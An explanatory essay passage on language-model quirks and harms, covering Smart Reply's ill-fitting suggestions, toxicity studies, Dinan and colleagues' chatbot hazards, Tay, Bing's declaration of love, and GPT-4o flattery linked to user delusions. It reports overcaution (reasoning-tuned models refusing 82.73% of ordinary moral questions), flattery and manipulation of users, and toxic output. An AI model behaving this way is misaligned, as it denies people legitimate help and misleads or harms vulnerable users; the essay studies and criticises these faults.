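| Offensive or otherwise inappropriate | "Leave me alone" |

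Only "Leave me alone" is hostile. "Thanks hon!" could offend a client but would be fine for a husband, while the misspelling and the slang would mostly have embarrassed Google. Limiting the network's vocabulary could have stopped swear words and some misspellings, but not "Leave me alone", because each of its words is harmless on its own. The team therefore relied on its approved list.

The list controlled the wording of replies but did not check whether they suited an email. It probably included "I love you", because that was one of the groups the team defined by hand. The human raters judged only whether a reply belonged to its group. "Thanks hon!" belongs with other thanks, and Kannan and colleagues describe no separate check of tone. Wenker (2022) reports in *Who Wrote this?* that Smart Reply also has filters on emotional statements.

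Some emails should get no suggested replies. The trigger model was supposed to withhold suggestions on sensitive topics, but the team had trained it to predict whether people would answer from a mobile device. Unless it had some further rule, it could learn to withhold suggestions for emails about an illness only if people tended not to answer them from mobile devices. Kannan and colleagues also thought it could help to show suggestions slightly too often, since an unused one does little harm. That is true of "Sounds good" below a newsletter, but "that's great news" below an email about a death could upset the reader even if they don't use it.

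Robertson and colleagues object that the Smart Reply team put questions of social fit into a catch-all category with offensive replies. To study such questions separately, they created 132 pairs of emails and replies, taking most of the replies from those a large email provider was suggesting in April 2019. In one pair, the writer says her doctor found her in good health, and the reply is "That's too bad." In another, the writer asks whether the recipient will be around, and the reply is "No." Both replies would suit other emails. Because the researchers chose which reply went with each email, the pairs don't show how often the provider's system made such mistakes. An editor who sorted the final set into seven categories agreed with the researchers on 71% of the pairs, which suggests that people can often see that a reply is wrong without agreeing on why.

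### Abuse and bias from the same training

A model trained by maximum likelihood learns to reproduce the insults and prejudices in its data as well as the thanks. Wenker describes an experimental writing program that suggested meeting "him" when the user mentioned an investor and "her" when the user mentioned a nurse. The developers removed every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how often language models produce toxic text, meaning text so rude or disrespectful that people are likely to leave a discussion. Five models each wrote 25 continuations for each of about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages, and an automatic classifier rated the results. When the opening wasn't toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 ranged from 44% to 60% across the models, and was 50% for GPT-3.

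A 50% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts implies that at least 2.7% of single continuations were toxic on average, because 1 − (1 − 0.027)²⁵ is about 0.5. The average is higher if some openings are much riskier than others. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a later Google model, describes even one toxic suggestion in 100 as very problematic for applications. But the test overstates the risk in ordinary use, because Gehman and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences with high toxicity scores and cut them in half. Many of the harmless openings therefore came from sentences that turned toxic in the second half.

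Their experiments with GPT-2 suggest that the training text is a cause. Further training on non-toxic web pages cut the figure for harmless openings from 48% to 23%, while training on toxic pages raised it to 77%. Banning a list of swear words and slurs only reduced it from 48% to 43%.

Stock replies and abuse can come from the same probabilities through different decoding methods. Suppose 6% of the replies to an email are "Thanks!", 0.1% are abusive, and no other single reply is as common as "Thanks!" A program that always picks the most probable reply will answer "Thanks!" every time and never produce abuse. Sampling will produce about 1,000 abusive replies over a million such emails. Sampling is the usual remedy for stock replies, so fixing them can expose a rarer and worse fault.

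Post-training has reduced toxic output without removing it. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared small open models before and after instruction tuning.

| Model | Toxicity after harmless openings | Toxicity after toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B, before | 21.7% | 99.5% |
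| Mistral 7B, after | 4.7% | 79.3% |

These percentages are probably the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation. Zhang and colleagues describe them as average toxicity scores, but that can't be right for the toxic openings, where most of the percentages are higher than the maximum scores in the same results.

Later training for another purpose can undo part of the improvement. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared instruction-trained models with versions trained further to reason. On 1,200 toxic openings, the average toxicity score was 17.72% for the instruction-trained models, 41.93% after fine-tuning on written-out reasoning and 31.37% after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned models still scored 40.89% when the instructions explicitly prohibited toxic content. They had also become overcautious, refusing 82.73% of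 ordinary questions about right and wrong, up from 0.52%.

### When harmless words do harm

Dinan and colleagues describe three hazards of chatbots. One is the Instigator effect, in which the chatbot itself starts the harm by producing offensive or otherwise damaging text. Whether the text is harmful can depend on the audience. In one of their examples, a chatbot read out a news article about the death of Santa Claus, which is unsuitable only for children.

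In the Yea-Sayer effect, a chatbot agrees with something harmful or responds to it badly. The stock reply "I agree with you!" is usually harmless, but it is harmful after a hateful statement. Dinan and colleagues warn that a chatbot could also agree with a user who hints at self-harm. Stock replies carry this risk because they can follow almost any message, including one that calls for disagreement or help. The risk is greater when a model leans towards "Yes" and "Sounds good", as Smart Reply did.

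In the Impostor effect, the chatbot gives unsafe advice when the user needs an expert, as Siri did about alcohol and painkillers. In an example from Galetzka and colleagues, a user asks whether to jump down a cliff and the chatbot calls it a good idea. They treat offensive, dull and repetitive replies as failures at the same task of contributing something appropriate to a conversation.

Cleaning the training data helps mainly with the Instigator effect. Dinan and colleagues cite a model trained on filtered data that produced less offensive text but still responded inappropriately to abuse. A system has to recognise dangerous situations to avoid the Yea-Sayer and Impostor effects.

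A stock reply can be an effective remedy for offensive text. In work by Xu and others that Dinan and colleagues describe, a classifier checked for offensive text from the user or the model, and when it found any, the program returned a fixed response. This worked better than cleaning the data or blocking phrases. The fixed response helps because the classifier triggers it only where it is needed. A response that changes the subject can defuse an insult, but it can be the wrong answer to a cry for help, for which Dinan and colleagues suggest consulting a human expert.

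### Hostile users and long conversations

Microsoft installed filters and tested its chatbot Tay on a small group of users before launching it in March 2016, but shut it down after it posted offensive messages on Twitter. According to The Next Web (2016), the company blamed a "coordinated attack" that exploited a specific vulnerability. Microsoft did not explain the vulnerability, so outsiders can't tell from its statement whether Tay learned the abuse from the attackers, repeated it on request or could already produce it.

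Bing declared its love for Roose during a two-hour conversation, without a coordinated attack. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into an unintended tone. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior*, the company said that long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the questions. Confusion about the question doesn't explain why the model turned to love. Reflected tone is a better fit, since the conversation had already moved on to dark fantasies, but Roose had not declared love for Bing.

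Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* offers the broader explanation that a long or unusual conversation can push a model out of the assistant role it learned in post-training. This is plausible, but Bing's case alone can't confirm it.

Bing's declaration to Roose included the line "You're married, but you're not happy", quoted in Pringle (2023), *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is becoming a pushy pick-up artist*. The line was about Roose's own life and would make no sense in most other conversations, so a penalty on common phrases would have done little to prevent it. Roose could see that something was wrong, but a lonely user might have taken the declaration seriously. In The New York Times' *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, Roose writes that Microsoft installed new guardrails after the column and that other companies restricted their chatbots too.

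### Affirmation that users believed

Flattery is harder to recognise as a fault than a sudden declaration of love, because it looks like an honest opinion. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, had used ChatGPT for several years for things like recipes. Understanding AI, which discusses his case under the heading of chatbot psychosis, reports that in May 2025 a question about pi led him into a philosophical discussion with the chatbot. When he compared current scientific models to a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, GPT-4o called this "incredibly insightful". OpenAI had begun to withdraw its most flattering update in late April, so that update alone probably doesn't explain the reply.

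*She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* (CBS News, June 2026) collects accounts from ChatGPT users who describe delusions. One of them, Micky Small, went to a beach in April 2025 for a date with a writer named Aven, who never came. The article links such delusions to chatbots that affirm grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas.

OpenAI admitted that its April 2025 update flattered users, so the evidence that the model's behaviour was at fault is firmer than the evidence that the flattery caused delusions. In these cases, the claim about delusions rests on accounts from users and reporters, which can't show how common the harm is or whether the same people would have formed similar beliefs without a chatbot. A study could test this by following similar people who use more and less flattering versions of a model. Testers who rate one answer at a time could miss the problem, since each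 compliment is harmless by itself.

### How suggested replies affect the people who use them

Some effects are too small to matter in one message but could add up over many. Hohenstein and colleagues had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy issue and randomly assigned who had access to suggested replies. Suggestions made up 14.3% of the messages, and people with access sent 10.2% more messages per minute. The more suggestions a person used, the more cooperative their partner rated them and the closer the partner felt to them.

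People gave lower ratings, however, to partners they suspected of using suggestions, even though their guesses matched actual use only weakly (a correlation of 0.22). The benefit of actual use is a causal estimate because access was random, but the link between suspicion and lower ratings is only a correlation. People may be quicker to suspect a partner they already dislike.

The evidence is mixed on whether suggestions change what people write themselves. In this experiment, a partner's use of suggestions made the other person's messages more positive, even after the researchers excluded suggested messages. In the other experiment by Hohenstein and colleagues, which compared positive and negative suggestions, the differences in tone almost vanished without the suggested messages. Google's suggestions also didn't make conversations significantly more positive than no suggestions. In an experiment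 on workplace messages, Wenker found that more positive suggestions led to more positive answers.

Openly labelling a message as AI-assisted also has a drawback. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) had participants judge whether an apology or an accusation suggested a warm or a cold sender, and they inferred less about the sender's character when the message carried such a label. *Human 2.0?* (2026), a review, concludes that people object less to AI itself than to the impression that the sender has handed over a personal effort. The labels and messages in the 2025 study were hypothetical, so the effect between friends could be larger or smaller.

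The number of people affected is uncertain. Robertson and colleagues write that suggested replies may make up 10% of all emails on major services, but the figure comes from the Smart Reply paper, which counted only replies sent from Inbox on mobile devices.

### Cosmetic faults or early evidence

One view is that quirks are cosmetic because users notice them and engineers correct them before they do much damage. For example, users could ignore Smart Reply's suggestion of "I love you", and the team got rid of it by adjusting a score.

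The opposing view is that quirks are early evidence of a gap between what developers wanted from a model and what they trained it to do. Smart Reply's developers wanted useful replies but trained the network to predict likely ones. Dinan and colleagues find a similar gap in evaluation, since researchers commonly judge chatbots by how humanlike or engaging they are, which doesn't directly measure effects on people.

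"I love you" supports both views, because it did little damage in an email app but revealed that the network was ignoring something important about the situation. The same weakness would matter more in a program that sent replies by itself. But a quirk can't show how dangerous a weakness is. Tay's abuse, Bing's declaration and GPT-4o's flattery also don't seem to share one cause. The absence of quirks isn't reassuring either. The reasoning models that Kini and colleagues tested had become better at mathematics but more toxic, and a user who asked only for mathematics would have seen no sign of the increase in toxicity. To show that quirks predict harm in general, researchers would have to check across many models whether those with more quirks also do more damage.

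If quirks are cosmetic, a developer can use clicks and complaints to correct them after release. This works for common, visible faults in text that a person approves, but it is a poor way to find rare and serious ones. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 100 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a test of 299 conversations. For a fault that occurs in one in 100,000, the same chance requires about 300,000 conversations. Small trials did not prevent the release of Tay or the flattering version of GPT-4o.

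If quirks are early evidence, the developer should look for the cause of each one and then test the same weakness where more is at stake. For the "I love you" quirk, the developer should give the model identical messages from a spouse and a client. For the lean towards "Yes", the test should use messages to which agreement would be dangerous, and for Bing's case, it should use long conversations. Kini and colleagues want developers to report measures such as toxicity and privacy alongside gains in reasoning. Such tests can reveal particular errors but can't prove that there are none. Dinan et al. (2022), in *SafetyKit*, found that the available tools could estimate how safe chatbots are relative to one another but had several shortcomings.

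Release decisions also depend on how developers weigh rare harm against common benefit. Dinan and colleagues imagine a companion chatbot that comforts millions of people and harms a handful. A developer who focuses on total benefit might release it, while one who puts individual rights first might not. Dinan and colleagues describe a possible rule that excludes any feature that even a small share of people strongly oppose. Under this rule, a model that overuses "Sounds good" could still suggest replies in an email app, but it could not answer people in crisis on its own.
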